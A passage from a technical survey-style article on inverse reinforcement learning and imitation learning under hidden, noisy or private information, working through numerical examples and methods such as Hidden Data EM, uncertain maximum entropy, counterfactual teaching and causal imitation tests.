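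3/8 · 2/3 + 5/8 · 2/5 = 1/2,

which is correct. Without hindsight he would have learned nothing about her route.

Now suppose he also lets the modelled policy depend on the traffic ahead, and sets the probability of taking the bridge to 2/3 before a jam and 2/5 before a clear road. In the next round he combines these probabilities with the traffic record again, which counts the same evidence twice and changes them to 4/5 and 4/13. After many rounds, the model describes a driver who foresees every jam, and takes the bridge when there will be one and the tunnel when there won't. The modelled share of bridge trips falls to 3/8, so the observer concludes that the real driver prefers the tunnel, with a reward gap of 0.511, although she has no preference.

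Making the same mistake with the misrecorded action, by letting the policy depend on the log entry, undoes the whole correction. The model then treats every entry as correct, so the rate returns to 0.74 and the inferred gap to 1.046.

The forward-backward algorithm, a standard tool for inferring hidden sequences, keeps the two information sets separate. One pass through the record carries information forward from earlier steps, and another carries it back from later ones. In Bogert's version, both passes use the same policy, P(a|s), which depends only on the present state. Later observations affect the estimates of earlier steps only when the algorithm combines the two passes.

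This algorithm also takes much less computation than listing every possible hidden sequence. If a robot goes out of sight in an area with five squares and has four possible actions, there are 20 combinations at each step and 64 million sequences over six steps. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of hidden steps, but the computation for the two passes grows only linearly. With several robots, even the two passes can be too slow, so Bogert uses random sampling instead.

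### Hidden steps

Bogert and Prashant Doshi proposed a simpler method in 2014, which matches the feature totals only over the states the observer can see. The observer doesn't have to guess what happened out of sight, and the computing time doesn't depend on how much is hidden. But several rewards may explain the visible behaviour equally well and imply different hidden behaviour, so this problem isn't convex either. The method also requires the same states to be hidden in every demonstration.

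*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this method maximises entropy over policies, which is not the same as causal entropy. The method treats the demonstrator as having drawn a complete policy at random, so the entropy includes uncertainty about choices in situations she may never reach.

In 2016, Bogert, Doshi and two colleagues applied latent maximum entropy, a principle that Shaojun Wang and colleagues had introduced for models with hidden variables. Their method, Hidden Data EM, divides each run into a part that the observer records perfectly and a part the observer misses entirely, and fills in the second part by expectation-maximisation. It maximises entropy over trajectories.

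Trajectory-level entropy is risky here because it treats chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. An observer who missed the outcome of the earlier gamble between +2 and −2 and used the trajectory model to infer it would nearly always infer a win. Bogert's forward-backward and sampling versions avoid this particular error by using the real transition probabilities and a policy to fill the gaps.

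Bogert compared the methods on a sorting task. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour, handling the 12 soft clay ones gently and the 12 hard ones normally. Cameras recorded the hand's path, but nothing measured grip force. The only clue to the grip was that gentle grabs took slightly longer on average, though the durations of the two kinds of grab overlapped a lot. A grab's duration is known only afterwards, but it is legitimate to use it to infer which grip the person had used. A robot arm then sorted the balls using each inferred reward. Its gentle grip was more likely to drop a ball, so it used a firm one unless the reward favoured gentleness.

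| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy without the hidden steps | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Matching visible totals only | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden Data EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy given the true grips | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The method that filled in the missing grip worked as well as the one that was given it. The table covers only one set of demonstrations and 24 balls per method. The gap between 11 damaged balls and none is still large enough to be convincing, but the gap between one dropped ball and three is not.

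In another simulation, a drone watched a fugitive for five steps at a time as he headed for a safe area. With everything in view, the simpler method of matching totals over policies gave the lowest error, which Bogert attributes to many runs ending before the fugitive reached his goal. When trees hid both the safe area and a dangerous one, ordinary maximum entropy failed because the features that mattered were never visible, while the other two methods performed about equally well. Only Hidden Data EM could handle a view that changed between runs.

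The 2014 approach also worked in a task where a robot watched two others on patrol and then tried to get past them undetected. Bogert added a model of how the patrollers make way for each other. In simulation, with enough observation time, the robot did about as well as one given the patrollers' true policies.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, consider expectation-maximisation slow and prone to local optima, so they look for the most probable reward after summing over everything that could have happened in the hidden parts. They report significantly better results than the previous method on a toy problem and a robot onion-sorting task. Summing avoids alternating between inferring and refitting, but the problem is still not convex, and the example of the two matching choices would still have two solutions.

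### Noisy records

Hidden Data EM requires every step to be either perfectly recorded or missing. Kris Kitani and colleagues had already addressed noisy records in 2012, when they used maximum entropy to forecast people's movements from video. Their model, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a hidden variable Markov decision process, includes the probability of each noisy observation given the person's true state. Osa and colleagues explain that the logs of these probabilities act as extra features in a trajectory-level model.

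Bogert and colleagues object that Kitani's method can give wrong results because it doesn't use the learned model to improve its estimate of where the person was. The binary example shows how much this could matter. An observer who assumes that both actions are equally likely and corrects the log only once gets a rate of 0.692 and a reward gap of 0.81, which is worse than not correcting the log at all.

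They also criticise *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) for maximising the entropy of a distribution that includes the records. This makes the result hard to interpret, since the records concern the sensor and not the demonstrator. It could also bring back the problem with joint entropy by favouring behaviour that the sensor records unpredictably.

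Uncertain maximum entropy maximises only the entropy of the behaviour and allows any recording probabilities, as long as they are known. Perfect records and completely hidden steps are special cases. The principle is stated for a distribution over any variable x, but the accompanying algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning builds on maximum causal entropy.

With unlimited data, the true distribution provably satisfies the corrected constraint. This isn't true if the observer instead replaces each record with its most likely explanation. In the binary example, the most likely action is always the logged one, so his estimate stays at 0.74 however long the log is. If the log were wrong 30% of the time, action 1 would be the most likely explanation of every entry, and he would conclude that the demonstrator always chooses it. In tests on random problems, with 1,100 runs for each sample size,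 the method that uses the most likely explanation stopped improving, while the method that uses the corrected constraint kept improving until it matched the result for unlimited data.

The main experiment again simulates a fugitive, this time with a hidden tracking device that sends signals to a radio tower. He moves among 11 positions towards one of two possible safe houses, and each move has its intended effect 90% of the time. The tower reports one of the 11 positions or no signal. Its reports are less accurate at long range, and it often misses signals from behind a mountain range. Bogert and colleagues compared their method with four others:

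- maximum causal entropy on the true movements, as the best case
- the most likely position for each report, which turns every missed signal into a visit to the wrong safe house
- maximum causal entropy with the missed signals left out
- a causal entropy version of Hidden Data EM, which fills in the missed signals but trusts the rest.

Bogert and colleagues measured how much value a learner would lose by following the inferred reward instead of the true one. With low noise, Hidden Data EM improved at first and then levelled off at a fairly high error. With high noise, the new method was the only one relying on the tower's reports that improved much after the first few runs. It was accurate at both noise levels, across 800 low-noise trials and 160 high-noise trials. The most-likely method was bound to fail, as they acknowledge by calling it an unrealistic worst case. Hidden Data EM is a fairer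 comparison, although the new method had the advantage of knowing the exact recording probabilities.

A missing entry can be evidence about which action was taken. Suppose the log never records the wrong action but loses half of the 1s and a tenth of the 0s. A demonstrator who chooses 1 with probability 0.8 then appears to choose it 69% of the time. Filling in the gaps as if losses were independent of the action leaves this figure unchanged. The observer can recover 0.8 by treating "no entry" as a third kind of record, with its own probability under each action.

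| Method | Treatment of the record | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Kitani and colleagues (2012) | Scores possible states against noisy video | Over trajectories |
| Bogert and Doshi (2014) | Matches totals over visible states | Over policies |
| Hidden Data EM (2016) | Fills in missing steps | Over trajectories |
| Bogert and colleagues (2022) | Infers every step from noisy records | Causal |

### Where the error rates come from

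All the corrections for noise depend on knowing the recording probabilities. The next table shows what an observer would infer from the same log, in which 74% of the entries are 1, under different assumptions about how often the log is wrong.

| Assumed error rate | Inferred p | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.740 | 1.046 |
| 5% | 0.767 | 1.190 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 1.386 |
| 15% | 0.843 | 1.680 |
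| 20% | 0.900 | 2.197 |
| 26% | 1.000 | Infinite |

Every row fits the log equally well, so the observer needs outside evidence about the errors. He could check a sample of entries by hand or add a second recorder. Two recorders that each make independent errors 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of entries, whatever the demonstrator does, so the observer can estimate their error rate from how often they disagree.

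If a trained classifier labels the recordings, its measured error rates can serve as the recording probabilities. Bogert (2021), in *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data*, warns against averaging the probabilities a classifier reports, because they reflect how common each label was in its training data. In the binary example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of both actions would assign 90% probability to each label it chose, and averaging its reports gives 0.692 again. The observer can correct each report by dividing out the training frequencies and multiplying in the current estimates of the real ones.

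### A later version and its convexity claim

Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, replace the corrected totals with a stricter requirement. The model must have the exponential form and must also predict every kind of record as often as it occurs. In the binary example, this rules out both false solutions, since p = 0 predicts that 10% of entries are 1s and p = 1 predicts that 90% are. The method solves a single constrained optimisation problem and does not use expectation-maximisation. It uses ordinary entropy and concerns repeated draws of a single variable, so applying it to sequences of choices would take further work.

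The two matching choices are a counterexample to Bogert and Kothe's claim that the new problem is convex and has a unique solution. The distributions with p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 both have the exponential form, give a match 68% of the time and have equal entropy. Averaging them makes the choices depend on each other, and no single weight on the number of 1s can produce that dependence. The proof of the claim relies on the fact that the solutions of one convex problem form a convex set, but the set here combines the solutions of many problems, one for each possible feature total.

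The experiments used random problems with ten possible outcomes and exact knowledge of how often each record occurs. The method recovered the true distribution almost perfectly in about 57% of runs. Most of the larger errors came from problems with fewer than six kinds of record, where very different distributions can produce the same data. Adding a second, independent channel reduced the average error considerably. With small samples, the method did no better than a simpler one that ignores the features while reconstructing the distribution.

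### Estimating how much is missing

The correction is harder when the observer doesn't know what the record lacks. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records, such as hospital data, that may omit observations the expert had. Their algorithm searches for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. They tested it on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and data from intensive care units.

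The size of the changes indicates how much information could be missing from the record, but not whether any is missing. An expert who saw exactly what the record contains but sometimes made mistakes would also need some changes to look optimal. Maximum causal entropy attributes such mistakes to randomness in her choices, so the two approaches can explain the same record differently.

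## When the demonstrator knows something the observer does not

Even an accurate record can mislead an observer if the demonstrator knew something he doesn't. We can see by how much if we reverse the guessing example, so that the demonstrator sees the coin flip W and the observer sees only the signal, which matches W 80% of the time. W is the demonstrator's private information because her choices depend on it and the observer does not see it.

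A correct guess still earns her 5 and a wrong one nothing, so the maximum causal entropy policy guesses W with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 0.993. Her guess agrees with the observer's signal with probability

0.8 · 0.9933 + 0.2 · 0.0067 = 0.796.

Suppose the observer assumes that she had only the same signal. He then takes 0.796 as the rate at which she followed it, which gives log odds of ln(0.796/0.204) = 1.361. Following the signal would be worth 0.6θ more than going against it, so he infers a reward of θ = 1.361/0.6 = 2.27 instead of 5.

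He can correct this by computing her policy from what she saw and then averaging over W. If p is the probability that she guesses the value her signal shows, then 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.796, so p = 0.9933 and the reward is ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5. As with recording errors, he must know how accurate the signal is. If he thought it was right 85% of the time, he would infer a reward of 2.48, and if he thought it was right 79% of the time, no reward could explain the record.

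The correction also needs a lot of data. A demonstrator who never made a mistake would agree with the signal 80% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than this one. The observer would need about 40,000 guesses for that difference to be twice the standard error.

### Totals that the learner cannot match

Suppose the observer fits a policy that uses only the signal, because that is all the learner will have, and requires the policy to match the demonstrator's average number of correct guesses. If he has looked up W, he knows this average is 0.993. No policy based on the signal is right more than 80% of the time, so the gap between the two averages never falls below 0.193 and, as with any unreachable total, the weight grows without limit. With a squared-weight penalty, the fitted weight is finite but depends mainly on the penalty strength λ, and is 2.85 with λ = 0.1 and 19.3 with λ = 0.01.

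If he never learns W, he might estimate the average from his own beliefs. He thinks each signal has an 80% chance of being right, so he credits the demonstrator with

0.796 · 0.8 + 0.204 · 0.2 = 0.678

correct guesses per round. A policy based on the signal can match this total, but the weight that does so is 2.27 again. His estimate leaves out the evidence about W in the guess itself. When she guesses against the signal, she is nearly always right and the signal wrong.

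Both attempts fail because they use the learner's information to model the demonstrator. The observer should infer her reward by maximising the entropy of her actions causally conditioned on what she saw, even if the learner will see less.

### Inferring, predicting and acting

Private information separates three tasks that have the same solution when everyone sees the same things.

| Task | Information to use | Result in the example |
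|---|---|---|
| Inferring the reward | What the demonstrator saw | A correct guess is worth 5 |
| Predicting her next guess | What she sees, averaged over what the observer doesn't know | It agrees with his signal 79.6% of the time |
| Choosing the learner's guess | What the learner sees | Always follow the signal, and be right 80% of the time |

The observer who inferred 2.27 correctly predicts that the demonstrator's guess will agree with the signal 79.6% of the time, so testing his predictions would not reveal his mistake. A learner that copied this prediction by following the signal on 79.6% of rounds would be right only 67.8% of the time. The demonstrator went against the signal because she knew it was wrong, whereas the learner would do so at random.

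A learner with the right reward may also need to do things that the demonstrator never did. One example is buying a test that reveals W, the perfect signal from the original guessing example, which cost 0.5 and was worth 1 to such a learner. A demonstrator who already sees W has no use for the test, so the record may not show anyone buying it. A learner with the wrong reward of 2.27 would value the test at 0.45 and refuse it. The observer must also get the price from a source other than the demonstrations, because a demonstrator who maximises her reward skips the test at any positive price.

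Asking the demonstrator for advice does not solve this problem. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier proof that a learner trained on such advice ends up with QMDP, an approximation that picks the action with the best average value, assuming the hidden state will become known after the next step. A learner that expects to find out W without the test will not take it. To account for the test's value, the learner has to plan with its own beliefs, as in a POMDP.

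### Why one's own action is not evidence

An observer who has no signal and sees the demonstrator guess 1 should assign probability 0.993 to W = 1, because the demonstrator's guess depends on W. When a learner with no signal makes the same guess, the probability stays at 0.5 because that guess doesn't depend on W.

Someone watching the demonstrator should therefore multiply the probability of each possible value of W by the probability of her action given that value. A learner that does this with its own actions commits the self-delusion described earlier. Suppose the learner has a signal favoring W = 1, writes down 1 as a provisional guess, and may still buy the test. The probability that W = 1 is 0.8, but if the learner treats its guess as if the demonstrator had made it, it will calculate 0.998. The test then seems worth less than 0.01, when it is worth 1.

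The error can also repeat itself. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, a program imitates an expert at a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the program treats its own pull as the expert's, the odds that this arm is best, compared with any other, go up by a factor of 6. A failure to pay out lowers them only by a factor of 3, so the odds after a failed pull are still twice what they were before it.

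The researchers list three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. The program with the error settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the program that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run. In one run, the program with the error pulled the same wrong arm 19 times. A program that copied the expert's 60% rate would do this in fewer than one in a thousand runs, so the expert in the simulation was probably less random than the one described.

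To train a program that avoids the error, they use a method they call counterfactual teaching. The program chooses its own actions, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what she would have done. The program is penalized for giving her action a low probability, but its own action determines what happens next.

Recorded demonstrations are not enough for this kind of training. If the program pulls a different arm from the demonstrator, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with that arm may come from an episode in which a different arm was best. More recordings would not help, because none of them identifies the best arm. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

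They apply the same reasoning to language models, which learn from text by people who had information the model lacks. A model that conditions on its own earlier sentence as if a knowledgeable person had written it will treat its own guess as evidence. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear.

### Learners that catch up

Some private information stays the same for a whole episode, which gives the learner time to work it out. Over a long episode, the learner can then match a total that it could not match in one round. Suppose W is fixed and a fresh signal arrives before every guess. A learner that goes with the majority of the signals so far is right 80% of the time on the first guess, 94.2% on the fifth and 98.0% on the ninth. By the thirteenth it is right 99.3% of the time, about as often as the demonstrator.

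Swamy and colleagues study the general case. They assume that the learner can eventually infer the hidden fact from the history and can recover from early mistakes. Whether the learner then comes to perform as well as the demonstrator depends on how it was trained. Off-policy methods, such as copying the recorded actions, train only on situations the demonstrator encountered, while on-policy methods also train on situations that result from the learner's own actions. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is on-policy, since its forward pass computes the feature totals of the fitted policy.

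For on-policy methods, they prove that the learner's average shortfall per step depends in the long run only on errors that persist late in the episode. Their bound for off-policy methods adds up all the errors, including the unavoidable early ones, and they prove that the shortfall is this large on some problems.

They tested this on a slot machine with five arms, where the feedback after each pull is sometimes wrong. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner either matched the expert or was still repeating its first arm after 2,000 pulls, and a slight change in the error rates could switch it between the two.

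A calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose the expert pulls the correct arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. A learner that mistakes its own pull for the expert's raises the odds of that arm, compared with any other, by a factor of 36. If 10% of the feedback is wrong, a bad result lowers those odds by a factor of only 9, and the learner keeps pulling the same arm. If 1% is wrong, a bad result lowers them by a factor of 99, and the learner tries another arm. The learner's behavior changes when about 2.7% of the feedback is wrong.

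They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. In one task, the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the off-policy learner the last five steps of history made it perform worse, because it learned to repeat its previous action. The on-policy learner did not get worse, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. These results come from four training runs per method, but they agree with reports of driving programs that keep braking or steering because they were already doing so.

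### Task-guided inference

Djeumou and colleagues put the learner's limited view into the maximum causal entropy problem as a constraint. As in the fully observed case, the unknowns are visit frequencies, μ(s) for each hidden state and ν(s,a) for each state and action. The learner's policy π(a|o) can depend only on its observations, so the frequencies must satisfy

ν(s,a) = μ(s) Σ P(o|s) π(a|o),

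where the sum is over observations. The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. For a learner with memory, they treat each pair of a state and a memory node as a larger state.

For given reward weights, they solve a series of linear programs:

1. Start from some policy and replace the entropy and the product of unknowns by straight-line approximations around it.
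2. Add slack variables, which let the approximate constraint fail slightly at a penalty, so that the program always has a solution.
3. Limit how far each action probability may move, because the approximation is good only nearby.
4. Solve the linear program, then compute the visit frequencies that the new policy would really produce.
5. If the true objective has improved, keep the new policy and allow larger moves. Otherwise return to the old policy and allow only smaller ones.

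They added the checking in the last two steps to a standard method. The procedure finds a local optimum, and an outer loop adjusts the reward weights by gradient descent. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* uses linear rewards, while the later version also allows rewards such as neural networks.

Their entropy is conditioned on the hidden states, although the policy sees only observations, so it counts noise in the observations as randomness in the choice. A learner that sees only the signal and earns 1 for a correct guess follows the signal 64.6% of the time if it maximises H(A||O) plus the expected reward. If the entropy is conditioned on W instead, the learner follows the signal 88.5% of the time, because the signal's errors already make its guesses look random to someone who knows W. The two entropies agree if each state always produces the same observation,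 as in their test maze.

Djeumou and colleagues recognise that the learner may be unable to match the demonstrator's totals if she saw more than it does, and they move the matching condition into the objective. The weights would still grow in the guessing example, because the gap would be at least 0.193 at every update. They also allow the observer to estimate the totals from beliefs computed from the recorded observations and actions. If the record contains only what the learner would see, this gives the 0.678 from before and a reward of 2.27.

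Their main remedy is to add a task specification, written in temporal logic, that supplies knowledge the demonstrations don't convey. In the maze, the learner sees only the walls next to it and should reach the exit without entering a trap. The specification requires it to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9. Of the two experts, the one who saw her exact position earned 48.22 on average, and the one with the learner's limited view plus some memory earned 47.83.

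Without the specification, a learner with no memory earned 57% less after learning from the expert with full information than from the one without full information. With ten memory nodes the drop was 18%, and with the specification there was almost none. The two experts earned nearly the same, so the drop must come from how hard the fully informed expert is to imitate. She never needed to work out where she was, so she probably never showed the learner how to do it.

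In a second task, the learner had to reach an exit without two patrols detecting it. It failed without a specification, but found an optimal policy when given the specification to stay undetected until it reached the exit, which is nearly the whole task. These results show that a modeller can replace missing information with instructions, but they are weaker evidence that the method recovers the demonstrator's reward.

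The same applies to a simulated ground robot that learned from ten drives by a human operator. The true reward heavily penalised gravel, but the operator often drove on it. The robot did better when it was also given the specification to avoid gravel. The paper reports a 294% difference in total reward but says the learner without the specification did better, which seems to be a mistake.

The solver scales well. On a problem with 36,361 states, it was the only solver tested that found a policy within the one-hour limit. On the small maze, an existing solver did better, earning 47.83 under the true reward compared with 46.32 for the new method with ten memory nodes.

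### Which causal graphs allow imitation

A learner may not need the reward if it can earn as much as the demonstrator by copying her. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show how to tell from a causal graph whether this is possible. For a single action that affects the reward, the test is:

1. Draw the graph, including the variables that the learner can't see.
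2. Delete the arrows out of the action.
3. Look for a set Z of variables that the learner can see before acting and that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

If such a set Z exists, a learner that copies P(action | Z) gets the same distribution of rewards as the demonstrator. If none exists, no method that uses only the graph and the record can guarantee this for every model with that graph. In the reversed guessing example, the path from the guess through W to the reward remains, and the signal doesn't block it.

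Their example is a program that learns to drive from drone videos of a highway. The human drivers reacted to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a simple version with yes-or-no variables, the drivers always earn a reward of 1. A program that copies the drivers' actions perfectly, given what the drone sees, earns 0.5 on average.

Seeing more can also make imitation worse. In another version, the record includes the braking of a car in the left lane, which depends on the tail lights and on the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The demonstrator's own action had nothing to do with the weather. If the learner uses the left car's braking to predict her action, its own action becomes linked to the weather, and the rewards change. The learner's reward distribution differed from the demonstrator's by 0.2937 when it used the braking and by 0.0018 when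 it ignored it. (The measure is the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

Even when the causal graph alone does not guarantee that imitation is possible, the actual probabilities may make it possible. In one numerical example, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time with the help of a hidden cause, but a learner that always takes the same action does equally well. To find such policies, Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded variable through which the action has all its influence on the reward. The learner then needs a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as in the demonstrations, and the recorded data must be sufficient to predict how each policy affects the variable. This resembles feature matching, except that the whole distribution has to match.

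*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to sequences of actions. Its example is a driver who hears car horns that a video dataset leaves out. The test for each action must account for the fact that the learner, not the demonstrator, will choose later actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend the approach from copying actions to inferring rewards. Knowing something about the form of the reward can help the learner do more than copy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which the version that used such knowledge consistently outperformed the expert, while causal copying only matched the expert.

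*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to simulated robots in mazes, where an episode can last more than a thousand steps. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has a compass instead, but a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot. A learner that relies on the compass turns into walls when the wind changes, so the method ignores the compass. Measured by success rate relative to the expert, earlier causal methods did well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

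| Task | Causal copying of actions | Causal adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, medium maze | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| Ant robot, large maze | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 30.8% | 0% |

The new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the causal graph almost never succeeded. The new methods use soft Q-learning, which has the same softened maximum as the maximum causal entropy recursion. To keep the graph test manageable, they use only a fixed window of recent steps, which is correct if influences die out quickly enough and the graph stays the same over time. The researchers designed the hidden causes and gave the methods the right graph, so the experiments don't test what happens when the graph is wrong.

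### When nobody knows what the demonstrator saw

In practice the observer may not know what the demonstrator could see. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that earlier causal methods often need a causal structure that isn't available. They use partial identification, which looks for the range of answers that fit the data instead of a single one.

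The guessing example shows how wide the range can be. The observer knows that his signal is right 80% of the time and that the demonstrator's guess agrees with it 79.6% of the time. All these explanations fit equally well:

| What she saw | What earned her the reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's signal | Matching the signal | 1.36 |
| The observer's signal | Matching W | 2.27 |
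| W | Matching W | 5.00 |
| A separate signal that is right 99.5% of the time | Matching W | 6.43 |

The signal is wrong on 20% of rounds and her guess disagrees with it on 20.4%, so whatever she saw, her guess is wrong on between 0.4% and 40.4% of rounds. If she is rewarded only for correct guesses, has accurate beliefs, and follows the maximum causal entropy policy, the reward must be at least 0.39. There is no upper limit, because a very large reward combined with a slightly unreliable signal of her own would also fit her observed guesses. The observer can still predict her guesses from his signal, as long as she keeps getting the same information.

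Learning W for a few past rounds would let the observer narrow the range quickly. The useful rounds are those in which the observer's signal was wrong. On those rounds, a demonstrator who had only that signal would have followed it 79.6% of the time, and one who saw W would have followed it 0.7% of the time, so a handful of rounds is enough to tell the two apart. Learning W would not separate the demonstrators in the last two rows of the table, because both guess W correctly 99.3% of the time. To separate them, the observer has to know whether the demonstrator's rare mistakes come from what she saw or from how she chose.
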